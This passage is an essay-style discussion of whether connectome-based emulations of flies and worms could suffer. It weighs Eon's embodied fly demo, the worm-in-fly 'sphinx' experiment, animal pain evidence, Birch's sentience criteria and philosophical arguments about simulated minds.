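Brain and body exchange signals every 15 ms, which Eon admits may be too slow for some behaviours.

The body, NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints and comes from a research group at EPFL in Switzerland. It is moved by controllers that had already been trained to imitate recordings of real flies. If two descending neurons, DNa01 and DNa02, signal a turn, the controllers work out what all six legs must do. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. But a real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and below them a nerve cord that produces most of the movements of walking. Eon chose by hand how strongly each of the few descending neurons it used should affect the body. The demo also displays activity from a separate model of the fly's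 visual system, which Eon describes as "decorative" because it hardly affects what the simulated fly does.

A virtual fly can walk without a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes an artificial neural network that learned from recordings of real flies to make a virtual body walk and fly realistically. In *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a hobbyist who rebuilt part of Eon's demo on a laptop recalls thinking at first that the fly had tasted sugar and chosen to walk towards it. The hobbyist was disappointed to find that the walking came from forced stimulation of P9, a neuron that commands forward movement. The fly's attempt at grooming did not look like grooming.

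Very little that happens to Eon's fly could count as harm. In the video it collects imaginary dust, cleans itself and eats a slice of banana. Stimulating the neurons that detect an approaching predator activates escape neurons in the brain model, but Eon hadn't yet connected the escape neurons to the body. The video is unlikely to show any suffering, and it can't rule suffering out because trained controllers produce the movements.

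### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington showed how misleading such movements can be by giving a virtual fly the nervous system of a worm. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Brunton had started the project months earlier and hurried to finish it when Eon's video came out.

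The team simulated all 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, using synapse counts to set the strength of each connection and transmitters to set its sign. The fly's body produced 148 signals about the position and movement of its parts. The team fed these at random into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, ignoring whether each neuron normally detects touch or chemicals. They then used deep reinforcement learning to train an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs, rewarding the network for matching the walk of real flies. They didn't train the worm's own connections.

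The result walked very much like a fly, even though a worm has no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons. The trained network at the output turned signals from the worm's nervous system into walking. Those signals only had to be varied enough, and a randomly wired nervous system could have supplied them too. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that other modellers should now compare results from the real connectome with results from a random one.

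Srinivas Turaga of Janelia thought that any random network might also produce a walking fly if it were attached to the fly's body the way Eon attached its brain model. Without more detail from Eon, nobody could tell whether the brain model was doing better than a random network. Philip Shiu, who now runs engineering at Eon, partly agreed and said that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name than "upload". The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning for training, while Eon describes controllers that learned by imitation and connections to the brain that its team set by hand. In both accounts, the ability to walk comes from outside the brain model.

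The sphinx undermines a common reason for thinking that a virtual animal feels something, which is that it moves like a real one. Someone who felt sorry for Eon's fly because of how it rubbed its antennae should feel just as sorry for the sphinx. Clumsy movement is likewise poor evidence that a virtual animal feels nothing, because a network could have bad states that never affect how the legs move. The sphinx doesn't undermine the 2024 brain model, whose results came without a trained network at the output and mostly disappeared when the researchers shuffled the wiring.

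### Worm models and the male fly

Nobody has yet built a model of *C. elegans* that reproduces the full range of its behavior, even though the worm should be an easy case, with only 302 neurons and wiring that biologists have mostly known since 1986. A more recent model than OpenWorm's, published in 2024, couples the worm's nervous system to a simulated body and surroundings. Brunton's team followed that model's method of setting connection strengths.

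The worm is the best evidence that a model can be crude even with a complete connectome, partly because wiring is only part of how a worm's neurons communicate. Shiu and colleagues cite recordings from living worms in which the wiring alone poorly predicted how activity spread between neurons. Some signals travel outside the synapses, as chemicals that drift between cells, and Shiu and colleagues expect their fly model to fail in the same way wherever such signals matter. Most worm neurons also respond in a graded way, without spikes, so the integrate-and-fire rule would be the wrong starting point for modeling them.

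The male fly connectome of 2026 includes the ventral nerve cord. The 2024 model covered only the brain, so Eon had to guess how commands reach the legs. Mineault calls the addition of the cord a potential "game changer" because modellers can now link a simulated brain to a virtual body through the fly's own wiring. The cord also carries signals from the body to the brain, so a model built on the new map could include the pathway from an injured leg to the brain. That matters more for the question of suffering than more realistic walking does. The map still consists of synapse counts, though, so the other omissions remain.

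### Does the model have what suffering needs?

On a functionalist view, the models are too crude to suffer if nothing in them does what suffering does. This test is better than counting what the models omit, because it explains why a particular omission matters. There is no agreed list of what suffering does, but a few candidates come up often: a bad state usually outlasts its cause, and an animal weighs that state against other needs and learns to avoid the cause.

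**Lasting negative states.** The effect of a single spike on a model neuron fades within about a tenth of a second. Neurons connected in loops could keep each other active for longer, and Shiu and colleagues point out that a similar model reproduced the activity of the fly's internal compass, which relies on such loops. But nobody has reported a lasting bad state in this model, and it lacks the chemicals that keep a real animal hungry, aroused or stressed. Each published experiment also simulated only one second.

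The model does better on **trade-offs**. When Shiu and colleagues stimulated its sugar and bitter neurons together, the bitter signal reduced the firing of the motor neuron MN9, and a strong bitter signal stopped it even when the sugar signal was strong. The little-understood taste neurons that suppress feeding could cancel a weak sugar signal but not a strong one. Living flies behaved the same way in both cases. This is a real trade-off between good and bad, but a very simple one, in which excitation and inhibition add up on the way to a motor neuron. The model has nothing like hunger that could change the result.

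The model can't learn from harm, because its connections never change. It would respond to its thousandth bitter taste exactly as it did to its first. It includes dopamine neurons, but they only push other neurons towards firing. Anyone who stimulates them as a punishment, as in the Doom project, has to add a learning rule before the punishment can have a lasting effect.

A stricter list comes from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, gives four conditions that any system must meet to suffer, whatever its hardware:

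- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that a bad state can be *its* state.
- Some of its states have negative value, in the sense that it wants them to end, and they become part of the self-model.
- It experiences these states as simply real, because it can't recognise them as representations inside its own head. Metzinger calls this transparency.

A system that fails any one of these conditions can't suffer. Nobody has found a self-model in the fly network, and the senses Eon describes give it little information about its own body beyond dust on the antennae and food at the legs and mouth. By this standard, the current model almost certainly doesn't suffer. The standard may be too strict, since anyone who thinks pain can occur without a sense of self will reject the second condition. Metzinger also offers little reassurance about future models, because he thinks we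 know so little that we should extend moral concern to any system that can activate a self-model, "however rudimentary".

The argument that the models are too crude to feel holds up fairly well for the 2024 model. The network clearly doesn't fill one of the three common roles, shows no sign of filling another, and fills the third only in part. Suffering is therefore unlikely on most functionalist lists. It remains possible on a very short list, which might require only a state that registers something bad and turns the creature away from it.

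### The dilemma of grain

This defence may not last long, because the missing roles are easy to add. A few lines of code are enough for a simple learning rule, a variable for hunger, or one that rises with damage and decays over several minutes. If only the broad pattern of causes and effects matters for suffering, a hobbyist could, in a weekend and possibly by accident, turn a network that probably can't suffer into one that might.

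A stronger defence could be that such additions are fakes, because what matters is how a real fly's neurons and chemicals produce the pattern, and a few lines of code don't reproduce that. This makes the argument from crudeness much stronger, since the models are far from matching a fly's chemistry. But it also makes uploading people harder. If a fly needs its receptors and neuropeptides to feel anything, a person presumably does too, and an upload would have to include them for the whole human brain.

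This dilemma is uncomfortable for anyone who cites the 2024 model as evidence that uploading is feasible. Andregg argued that the model's success shows how much of the information is in the wiring, "which is great for the feasibility of full emulation". But the more of the information is in the wiring, the harder it is to claim that the model is missing something essential. Andregg was consistent, and took seriously the possibility that the fly has experiences. Another enthusiast might be tempted to stress the wiring's importance to investors but play it down when asked about suffering.

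The same link shows up in forecasts. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated many possible futures for the technology and found that emulation tended to arrive earlier in those where less detail was enough. So in most futures where people get uploads soon, fairly crude models work. Those are also the futures where there is the most reason to think that crude models of animals can feel. The link could fail, because the right behaviour might need less detail than feeling does. But anyone who relies on that possibility should worry that early human uploads wouldn't feel either.

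It is inconsistent to say that crudeness rules out feeling in an emulated fly but doesn't matter in an emulated person. Two positions avoid this. One is that feeling needs a lot of chemical detail, which makes uploading a distant prospect. The other is that broad organisation is enough but today's fly model lacks it, which means reconsidering whenever someone adds a learning rule. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, the 2024 model is a spiking network, at the coarse end of the range that most of their experts thought an emulation would need. Its level of detail may therefore not be far wrong, though the model still lacks much that belongs at that level.

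### What would change a dismisser's mind?

It helps to ask anyone who thinks the models are too crude to feel which addition would make them reconsider. Mineault's list of what a connectome lacks includes the strength and delay of each synapse. Measuring all of these and adding them to the model probably wouldn't, on its own, persuade Mineault that the simulated fly had become conscious. If it wouldn't, then their absence wasn't the real reason for denying that the fly was conscious.

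Better candidates would be a learning rule taken from real flies, neuromodulators that put the network into lasting states, signals from an injured body, and a close match between the model's activity and recordings from a living fly. The Carboncopies Foundation suggests checks of this last kind, such as whether a digital fly has the same internal compass as a real one, shifts between states as a real fly does, and carries the memories of the scanned individual. It also wants modellers to examine the network when the fly is idle. The 2024 model would do badly on that check because it has no activity without stimulation.

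Linssen and Koene propose a larger set of tests for human emulations. Some compare the statistics of the network's activity with a real brain's, such as how often neurons fire, how regular the gaps between spikes are and how strongly neurons fire together. Others are ordinary psychological tests of memory, planning and language. They warn that passing even the full set would be necessary but not sufficient to show that an emulation is faithful, and that there is no consensus on which capacity gives a being moral status. None of these tests detects feeling directly. But for a functionalist, each test a model passes is a reason to take its possible feelings more seriously, and someone who dismisses the risk could say in advance how many passes would be enough to change their mind.

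Some people will answer that no addition to a model would change their mind. That's a legitimate position, but it is the claim that no simulation can feel, however detailed.

### Could crudeness make things worse?

Metzinger suggested that cruder models are less safe, contrary to what the argument has assumed so far. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes him asking what we would think of scientists who wanted to engineer human infants with cognitive and emotional deficits to study how they develop. No ethics committee would allow it. But the first machines to meet the minimum conditions for consciousness could be much like those infants. They would have all sorts of deficits and experience them, and nobody on the committee would represent these machines.

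Linssen and Koene take Sandberg's worry about flawed scans and brain-damaged emulations a little further. They think a cheap, low-fidelity emulation might be prone to mental disorders, including some "not found in nature" that result from particular design decisions. They also think running an emulation at too low a fidelity for a long time could damage it, and that the operator might be to blame.

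In an animal, some circuits produce distress and others end it. A model that copied only the first kind could get stuck in a bad state. The missing part might be a single neuropeptide that doesn't show up in the microscope images. In the glutamate test, changing one assumption, the sign of a single transmitter, was enough to stop bitter taste from suppressing feeding. In a more complete model, a similar mistake might stop the model from suppressing distress.

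The natural reply is that most mistakes produce noise. Suffering presumably takes considerable organisation, and there are far more ways to break an organised system than to turn it into another one that suffers. If a simulated brain's activity looks nothing like the real animal's, there is little reason to think it has the animal's feelings.

The fly model gives the reply some support. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights, the response to sugar usually disappeared rather than turning into a different one. MN9 didn't fire in 99 of 100 runs. But shuffling is an extreme kind of error that affects every connection independently. Modellers are more likely to make systematic errors, such as leaving out one chemical everywhere or making every synapse a bit too strong. Shiu and colleagues also tested the effect of changing every synapse in the same way. The model still got 85%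 of its predictions right when all the synapses were 30% weaker, and 88% when they were 30% stronger. So a systematic error can leave most of the model's organisation intact while changing how it behaves. Similarly, a drug that acts on one kind of receptor can make someone terribly anxious without turning their brain activity into noise.

How much a model's defects matter depends on how close it is to working. Metzinger's comparison is about machines that already meet the minimum conditions for consciousness. Today's fly model probably doesn't meet them, so its defects probably don't hurt anyone yet. The danger is greatest for an emulation that is nearly right, with enough of the brain in place to feel something but not enough to feel it normally. Some of the imperfect candidates that Koene expects researchers to discard would probably be at that stage.

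Modellers could also simplify emulations deliberately to prevent suffering. Sandberg told Live Science that researchers might give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out their pain systems. Metzinger's conditions support the same strategy, since blocking any one of them would be enough to prevent suffering. Choosing what to omit is much better than hoping that accidental omissions will prevent suffering. But modellers would need to know which parts of the brain to leave out, and removing the circuits for pain might not prevent fear.

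## Do worms and flies feel anything? Evidence from animal experiments

Better models would weaken the claim that today's models are too crude, but not the claim that worms and flies feel nothing. However, Overgaard (2021) points out in *Insect Consciousness* that scientists have no empirical method for deciding whether another species is conscious, and that theories disagree about whether consciousness requires particular neural structures. Biologists look for indirect signs instead, and they have found more of them in flies than in worms.

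### Looking for pain in an animal that can't report it

An injured dog winces, limps, licks the wound, avoids the place where it got hurt and seeks out painkillers. Together these signs make it very likely that the dog is in pain, though they don't prove it. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues use this example in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* (2023) to explain how to judge whether insects feel pain. They apply eight criteria that the philosopher Jonathan Birch and colleagues drew up in 2021 for a UK government review of octopuses, crabs and their relatives.

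| Criterion | What the animal must have or do | Adult flies | Also present in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Nerve cells that detect harm | Yes | Unconscious humans |
| Integrative brain regions | Areas that combine different senses | Yes | Unconscious humans |
| Integrated nociception | A path from the nociceptors to those areas | Yes | Unconscious humans |
| Analgesia | Drugs or its own chemicals change its response to harm | Yes | Unconscious humans |
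| Motivational trade-offs | Weighs harm against reward | Yes | |
| Flexible self-protection | Tends or guards the injured spot | Not settled | Decerebrate rats |
| Associative learning | Learns about harm in ways that go beyond the simplest conditioning | Yes | Decerebrate cats, in basic forms |
| Analgesia preference | Seeks out painkillers when injured | Not settled | |

The scores for flies come from *Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022), which assessed six orders of insects, both young and adult. The review drew on more than 350 studies, according to a summary by Barrett, Chittka and colleagues, all of whom worked on it. Adult flies and mosquitoes met six criteria, as did cockroaches and termites. Crabs and their relatives, which UK law now protects, had met only five. Adult bees, wasps and ants met four, and a later experiment, *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective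 behavior in bumblebees*, probably adds a fifth. The reviewers found no good evidence that any insect had failed a criterion, but in many cases nobody had run the test.

Most of the data for each order come from one or two species. This limits what we can conclude about other flies, such as mosquitoes, but it matters less for brain emulation because *Drosophila* is both the standard laboratory fly and the one that modellers copy.

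Flies meet six of the eight criteria, but the last column of the table shows why no single criterion is decisive. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, point out that an unconscious person still has nociceptors, the relevant brain regions, the path between them and a response to painkillers. Decerebrate animals, in which surgeons have cut off the higher parts of the brain, can still protect an injury or learn simple associations. So five of the six criteria that flies meet, all except the trade-offs, are also met, at least in a basic form, by bodies that most scientists think feel nothing.

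This is less damaging than it looks, because the criteria are meant to show whether a kind of animal can feel, and an unconscious person belongs to a kind that can. The decerebrate animals are more of a problem, because they show that quite sophisticated behaviour can continue without most of the brain. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) give another example in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*. An animal that has received many shocks it couldn't escape may stop trying to escape even when it could. Rats with severed spinal cords and headless cockroaches do this too, so behaviour that looks like despair can occur without the brain.

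Trade-offs are harder to dismiss. Crump and colleagues describe bumblebees that put up with unpleasant heat to get sugar water. The bees made similar choices when the experimenters removed the heat and sugar and left only the cues the bees had learned to associate with them, so the bees must have been relying on memory. In a simpler trade-off, hungry flies are less likely than well-fed ones to jump away from extreme heat. Headless flies can still jump, but hunger no longer makes a difference, so the weighing presumably happens in the brain.

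Under the framework, an animal that meets five of the eight criteria shows "strong evidence" of sentience. Fischer and colleagues stress that this label means the evidence justifies some precautions, not that sentience is more likely than not. They defend the low bar by comparing insects with birds. When the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to birds in 1970, the published evidence on birds met three of the criteria by their count. If Congress was right to act on that, they argue, it is hard to object to a bar of five. Fischer and Barrett are both directors of an insect welfare society, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting them. The comparison is weaker if bird sentience already seemed likely in 1970, before anyone looked at the studies, but Fischer and colleagues reply that many people then still thought of birds as automata.

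### What experiments on flies have found

In *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization* (2019), Khuong, Wang and colleagues at the University of Sydney tested whether an injury could leave flies oversensitive for weeks, as nerve damage does in some people. They cut off the right middle leg of week-old flies and later put the flies on a plate that warmed in steps from 25 to 42 °C. They counted jumps on video without knowing which flies had lost a leg. They ran nine groups of ten flies for each condition.

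Uninjured flies mostly ignored the plate at 38 °C and made about three escape attempts a minute at 42 °C. Injured flies also tried to escape at 38 °C. This change didn't show in the first two days, but it appeared by day five, peaked by day seven and was still there after 21 days. The injured flies moved at their normal speed, so they weren't simply more active.

The team also found that the injury caused this oversensitivity by killing about 40% of the inhibitory neurons in the part of the nerve cord that serves the middle legs. When the researchers blocked this cell death, the flies did not become oversensitive. When they made the nociceptors of uninjured flies less responsive to inhibition, those flies also tried to escape at 38 °C. People with chronic pain from nerve damage can also lose inhibition of this kind.

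The experiment was careful, but it is better evidence of how flies become oversensitive than of whether they feel pain. The inhibitory neurons died in the nerve cord, and the team found no similar loss in the brain, so the injury may only have strengthened a reflex-like response. The response seems to need the brain, because stimulating the leg of a headless fly did not trigger an escape, but the brain might just be passing on a command to jump. The flies also showed the change only on a warm plate, and nobody knows whether the injury bothered them the rest of the time.

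Others have since used the same method. *Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain* (2026) again found that flies became oversensitive to heat after losing a leg. *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant* (Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes, 2026) applied the method to black garden ants, with 70 to 100 ants per treatment. Four days after losing the end of a leg, ants sped up at 36 °C, while uninjured ants sped up at 38 °C. Ants with a burned leg sped up only at 40 °C, although they started spending more time moving at a lower temperature than the controls. The effect is therefore not limited to flies, but it seems to depend on the type of injury and on what the researchers measure.

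Some of this sensitisation happens before any signal reaches the brain. Boivin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeatedly activated the nociceptors of fly larvae and found that the nociceptors themselves stayed more active afterwards (*A positive feedback loop between sensory and octopaminergic neurons underlies nociceptive plasticity*).

Jones, Sustar and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that the brain is involved. For *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila*, they bred flies in which red light activates one chosen type of sensory neuron, and lit two quarters of a round arena. Among the body's touch, position and harm sensors, only one type made the flies both flee and stay away, a group of 30 neurons in the abdomen that respond to heat of about 40 °C. The flies kept avoiding the lit quarters for at least 30 seconds after the light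 went off, and avoided them more strongly with each trial. Headless flies never ran away, but kicked and groomed the abdomen instead.

The team then traced the 30 neurons through connectomes of the nerve cord. About half of their output synapses connect to neurons that run up to the brain, compared with less than 30% for the neurons that sense touch or leg position. One group of these ascending neurons connects to dopamine cells that help flies form bad memories, and activating that group alone made flies avoid a place. This pathway is part of the wiring data that modellers can download.

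But avoidance is a poor measure of pain. In the same arena, Jones and colleagues activated cells in the antenna that detect mild warmth (30 to 35 °C), and the flies avoided the light even more strongly. Presumably a fly can dislike a place without being in pain there. However, a dislike that feels bad would still be mild suffering.

The best-known recent study of the fly's mental abilities, published in *Nature* in 2022, isn't about pain. *Flies Possess More Sophisticated Cognitive Abilities than Previously Known* (Aguilera, 2022) describes it for the University of California San Diego, where most of the researchers work. The researchers tethered flies inside a virtual reality arena that turned as the flies beat their wings. An upright T meant that an infrared laser would heat the fly, and an upside-down T meant that it wouldn't.

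In the easy version, the heat came on while the T was still visible. In the hard version, the T disappeared 5 to 20 seconds before the heat, so the fly had to keep some trace of it in memory. Flies learned both versions. A gentle puff of air during training made the memory fade faster, which suggests that the flies had to pay attention. They also needed dopamine to learn.

The result matters here because researchers have tentatively linked learning across such a gap to awareness in humans. It also makes the fly's score for learning more impressive than a decerebrate cat's. But having a short-term memory is not the same as feeling something, and programmers have given software short-term memory for decades.

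Chittka and colleagues suggest a test that might tell us more. When people hear a series of identical tones and then a different one, their brains react even if they are unconscious. When a learned pattern of tones changes, the reaction in higher brain areas is associated with awareness. So far researchers have tested flies only with the simpler change. The case for awareness in flies would be much harder to dismiss if they noticed a change of pattern, while a consistent failure to notice would give sceptics some of the negative evidence they lack.

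### Why some scientists still doubt it

Shelley Adamo, who studies insect behaviour at Dalhousie University, is one of the main sceptics. In *Is it pain if it does not hurt?* (2019), Adamo argues that human pain comes from a network that combines signals of harm with memory, emotion, thought and self-awareness, and sees little evidence of such a network in insects. Insects might have a modest form of pain without it, but even that would take some neurons, and Adamo doubts that the benefit would justify them. Simple artificial circuits can produce useful behaviour without any experience. If insects do feel something like pain, Adamo expects it to lack "distress" and "sadness".

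Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, think instead that feeling a stimulus requires the brain to be aware of its own processing of that stimulus. They think this awareness requires layers of circuits that predict what the brain's sensory processing will do next. On their view, an animal without these layers feels nothing, however well it learns.

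Both arguments infer what feeling requires from humans, who have all of these capacities. Human pain may involve self-awareness because humans are self-aware, and a simpler animal might feel pain without self-awareness or the others. Newborn babies probably don't reflect on their own sensory processing, yet few people now doubt that they feel pain.

As Birch describes in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, many sceptics regard insects as "natural zombies", which do clever things without any experience. They argue that engineers could build a robot to do the same things, and that nobody would think it was conscious.

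Chittka and colleagues reply that this objection applies just as well to vertebrates, since engineers could also build a robot that limps like a dog. They add that evolution wouldn't produce animals that only pretend to feel, because that would be wasteful. Adamo also argues from efficiency but reaches the opposite conclusion, that insects wouldn't evolve feelings they don't need. Both arguments are weak because nobody knows how many neurons feelings require.

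The robot argument is a strange one for a supporter of brain emulation to use. If the robot behaves like a fly but works differently inside, its lack of feeling wouldn't be evidence about flies. If it also works like a fly inside, it is an emulation, and saying that it obviously feels nothing assumes the answer to the question at issue.

The sceptics have shown that the evidence for insect pain is compatible with insects feeling none. It is reasonable to think insect pain is unlikely, as Adamo does, or to give it a higher probability. But even if it is unlikely, that doesn't justify telling researchers who model fly brains that they can ignore the possibility. Adamo herself reports taking precautions for the insects in her laboratory.

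### The nematode's 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, is a much better case for the claim that small animals feel nothing. A pair of neurons near its nose responds to harsh touch, strong salt and various noxious chemicals, and makes the worm back away. This detection of harm, called nociception, could easily be a reflex.

In an experiment in Japan, worms responded to an electric shock for longer than a reflex lasts. Tee, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response in the nematode*, put worms on a small patch of the bacteria they eat and ran an alternating current through the plate. At 30 volts, the worms sped up from about 0.1 mm per second to two or three times that speed and left the food. After a 5-second shock, they stayed fast for about a minute and a half. They moved just as fast when bacteria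 covered the whole area between the electrodes, although worms normally slow down on food.

Tee and colleagues suggest that this could be a simple form of emotion, akin to fear. It outlasts its cause, it seems to be negative enough to override food, and a stronger shock can make it last longer. But the effect of shock strength isn't consistent. At 75 volts most worms slowed down during the shock and sped up only afterwards, and after a full minute at 75 volts they didn't speed up at all. A lasting state is also easy to build, even in software. The worm's response might count as fear under the coarsest kind of functionalism, but it's weak evidence of fear under most other kinds.

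Mutants that can't process certain neuropeptides properly kept moving fast for much longer after the shock than normal worms did, so these neuropeptides apparently help to end the state. Simple connectome models leave them out. If such a model included whatever starts the state, it might therefore stay in the state longer than a living worm would. Nakasone, Hanabaru and colleagues (2026) have since published the procedure in detail in *Tracking AC Electric Stimulation–Induced Persistent Locomotion Behavior in the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, so modellers could use it to test their models.

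In 2016 the philosopher Colin Klein and the neurobiologist Andrew Barron gave the best-known reason for drawing a line between insects and worms. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In vertebrates, the most basic kind of experience depends on the midbrain and nearby structures, not on the cortex. Children born with almost no cortex can still seem awake and show pleasure or distress.
2. These structures combine information about the animal's body, its needs and its surroundings into a single model of a moving body in space, which the animal uses to decide what to do.
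3. The insect brain has different parts that do the same job.
4. So insects probably have basic experience as well.

*C. elegans* lacks such a model, according to Klein and Barron. A hungry ant or bee returns to a place where it has found food before, while a hungry worm just moves around more until it runs into some. The worm reacts to what is touching it now and to its own internal state, and doesn't seem to represent anything further away.

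Those who think consciousness needs the cortex reject the first step of this argument. They can say that the midbrain keeps the cortex awake, as a power supply keeps a computer running, and that the children in question usually have some cortex left. If they are right, the comparison with insects fails even if insects have the model.

It's also not obvious why experience should require a model of space. An animal needs one to navigate but not to feel ill, and a person can feel dreadful without being able to say where. An animal that can't represent the far side of its dish might still have states that are bad for it. If so, Klein and Barron have shown at most that worms don't experience a world, which leaves open whether they suffer.

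The model may also be too easy to have. A self-driving car combines data about its own position, its battery and nearby objects and uses them to choose what to do. Klein and Barron could answer that the car has no needs of its own, or that its model isn't unified in the right way. But then much of their argument would depend on the needs or the kind of unity, and they would have to say more about what those are.

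Barrett, commenting on the summary of the insect review, gives a separate reason to think worms are different. According to the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine, *C. elegans* fails the second of the eight criteria because it has no brain region that integrates the senses. Barrett considers this real evidence of absence because biologists have mapped the worm's entire nervous system. Whether the worm fails the criterion depends a little on what counts as a region. Other researchers have found that hungry worms are more willing than fed ones to cross a ring of harmfully concentrated sugar to reach the smell of food, so something in the worm's 302 neurons must be combining information about danger, smell and hunger.

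On balance, the case that worms feel anything is weak. They do a few of the things that make people suspect pain in other animals, but in very simple ways. An emulated worm therefore probably wouldn't suffer, whether or not computers can feel.

### What experts believe

In April 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers published the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which found strong support for consciousness in mammals and birds. As *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025) reports, they also saw a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, "including, at minimum, cephalopod molluscs, decapod crustaceans and insects". They didn't name nematodes. They said it is irresponsible to ignore a realistic possibility that an animal is conscious when making decisions that affect it. People who doubt insect consciousness had little reason to sign, so the declaration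 shows that the view is respectable but doesn't show how many experts hold it.

Birch, who helped to organise the declaration, makes a similar distinction in his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*. He calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore, and if there is enough evidence to work out what precautions would help. Insects qualify, but nematodes are at most an "investigation priority", meaning that further research might change their status.

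The 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers asked which kinds of thing include some conscious members. These are the shares who accepted or leaned towards each answer:

| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| Cats | 89% |
| Fish | 65% |
| Future AI systems | 39% |
| Flies | 35% |
| Worms | 24% |
| AI systems of the time | 3% |

Flies and worms are closer together in this survey than in Birch's scheme. Most philosophers aren't experts on insects, and they answered before most of the work on flies that this section describes. The survey also asked about consciousness, not suffering. Still, about a third of them were inclined to think that flies are conscious, so philosophers as a group don't take it for granted that flies aren't. Slightly more said the same of future AI systems, so evidently many of them don't think that being artificial rules out consciousness.

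### From the animal to its emulation

The evidence so far comes from animals, but a functionalist has to apply it to emulations too. If what matters is how a fly's nervous system is organised, and an emulation copies that organisation in enough detail, the emulation feels whatever the fly feels. A functionalist who thinks there is a one in five chance that flies can suffer should therefore give a faithful digital copy the same chance. Doubt about whether the copy is faithful could justify a lower figure, and anyone should have that doubt about today's fly models, but this is the argument from crudeness again rather than an objection to digital minds.

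The eight criteria already lean toward functionalism. Fischer and colleagues explain that Birch and his co-authors chose criteria based on what a trait does. An older list for vertebrates required opioids, whereas the new one accepts any chemical that does the same job. The framework allows that different biological parts could support feeling in animals, and a functionalist thinks silicon could too.

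It would be a mistake, though, to apply the behavioural criteria directly to the software. A programmer who had read them could write a program in an afternoon that meets them by guarding a virtual wound, weighing damage against food and learning to avoid shocks. The same behaviour is better evidence in an animal, because nobody designed the animal to meet the criteria. It makes more sense to judge the living fly first and then ask how much of it the model copies.

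*Phenomenal interface theory* argues that lists of markers can suggest that an insect is conscious without explaining how or why. This is a practical problem for emulation, because even someone who felt sure that flies suffer wouldn't know whether the suffering depended on the wiring, the chemistry or something else, and so wouldn't know which models might suffer too.

Neuron counts don't settle whether an animal can feel either. A fly has some 166,000 neurons and a human has about 86 billion, but roughly four-fifths of the human neurons are in the cerebellum, and people born without a cerebellum are conscious. Faunalytics' *It’s Time To Stop Assuming That Insects Don’t Feel Pain* also notes that some insects have larger brains than some vertebrates. Counts are even less useful for software. Spaun, the problem-solving model from Waterloo, has 2.5 million neurons and a bee has about one million,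 yet hardly anyone would conclude that Spaun is more likely to suffer. A very small count can still matter indirectly, because the worm's 302 neurons may not be enough for the kind of organisation that feeling requires, though a functionalist would have to say what kind that is.

The sceptics' requirements for feeling also imply a risk in uploading people. Adamo's pain network and the self-monitoring circuits that Key and colleagues describe are both kinds of organisation. If flies feel nothing because they lack these, a functionalist can dismiss the risk of suffering in an emulated fly. But humans have both, and so would a good human emulation. On this view, the risk is absent in the first emulations and appears at some point on the way to human ones, without any change in the technology to signal it.

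The risk of suffering would probably arrive early. Researchers have already recorded most of the brain of a vertebrate, the larval zebrafish, and some plan to emulate a mouse. Hardly any scientists doubt that mice feel pain. Anyone who sets the risk aside because worms and flies are simple will need a different reason by the time researchers emulate a mouse.

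## Is a simulated brain only a description of one? Arguments from theory

One reason would still be available for an emulated mouse, and even for an emulated person. If a program can only ever describe a brain, it makes no difference which animal the brain came from or how good the description is. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, collect the comparisons that make this sound like common sense. A simulated hurricane makes no wind, a simulated furnace heats no room, and a simulated stomach digests no lunch. As an argument, it goes like this:

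1. A simulated storm gets nothing wet.
2. A simulated brain is like a simulated storm. It represents feelings, as the storm represents rain, without producing any.
3. So a simulated brain feels nothing.

Nobody disputes the first premise, so the argument depends almost entirely on the second, which as stated comes close to assuming the conclusion. Its defenders need to say what a real brain has that the program lacks. They give different answers, and which machines could feel depends on which answer is right.

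### What the program might lack

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that programs lack the brain's causal powers. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook for turning written Chinese questions into written Chinese answers. Even if the answers were perfect, the person wouldn't understand them. Searle concluded that following formal rules is never enough for understanding. He held that brains produce minds through their biology, much as stomachs digest food, and that a machine could produce a mind only if it had equivalent powers. He didn't claim that only neurons could have these powers, but, as Chalmers notes, he denied that water pipes organised like a brain would be conscious.

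Searle left it to biology to find out which causal powers these are, and that is a problem for his argument. If they are powers to pass signals and move muscles, electronics can have them. If "causal powers" just means whatever produces feeling, saying that programs lack them only restates the second premise. Similarly, Kanai and Ma argue that if the room as a whole had the same internal organisation as someone who understands Chinese, Searle would have to say what was still missing.

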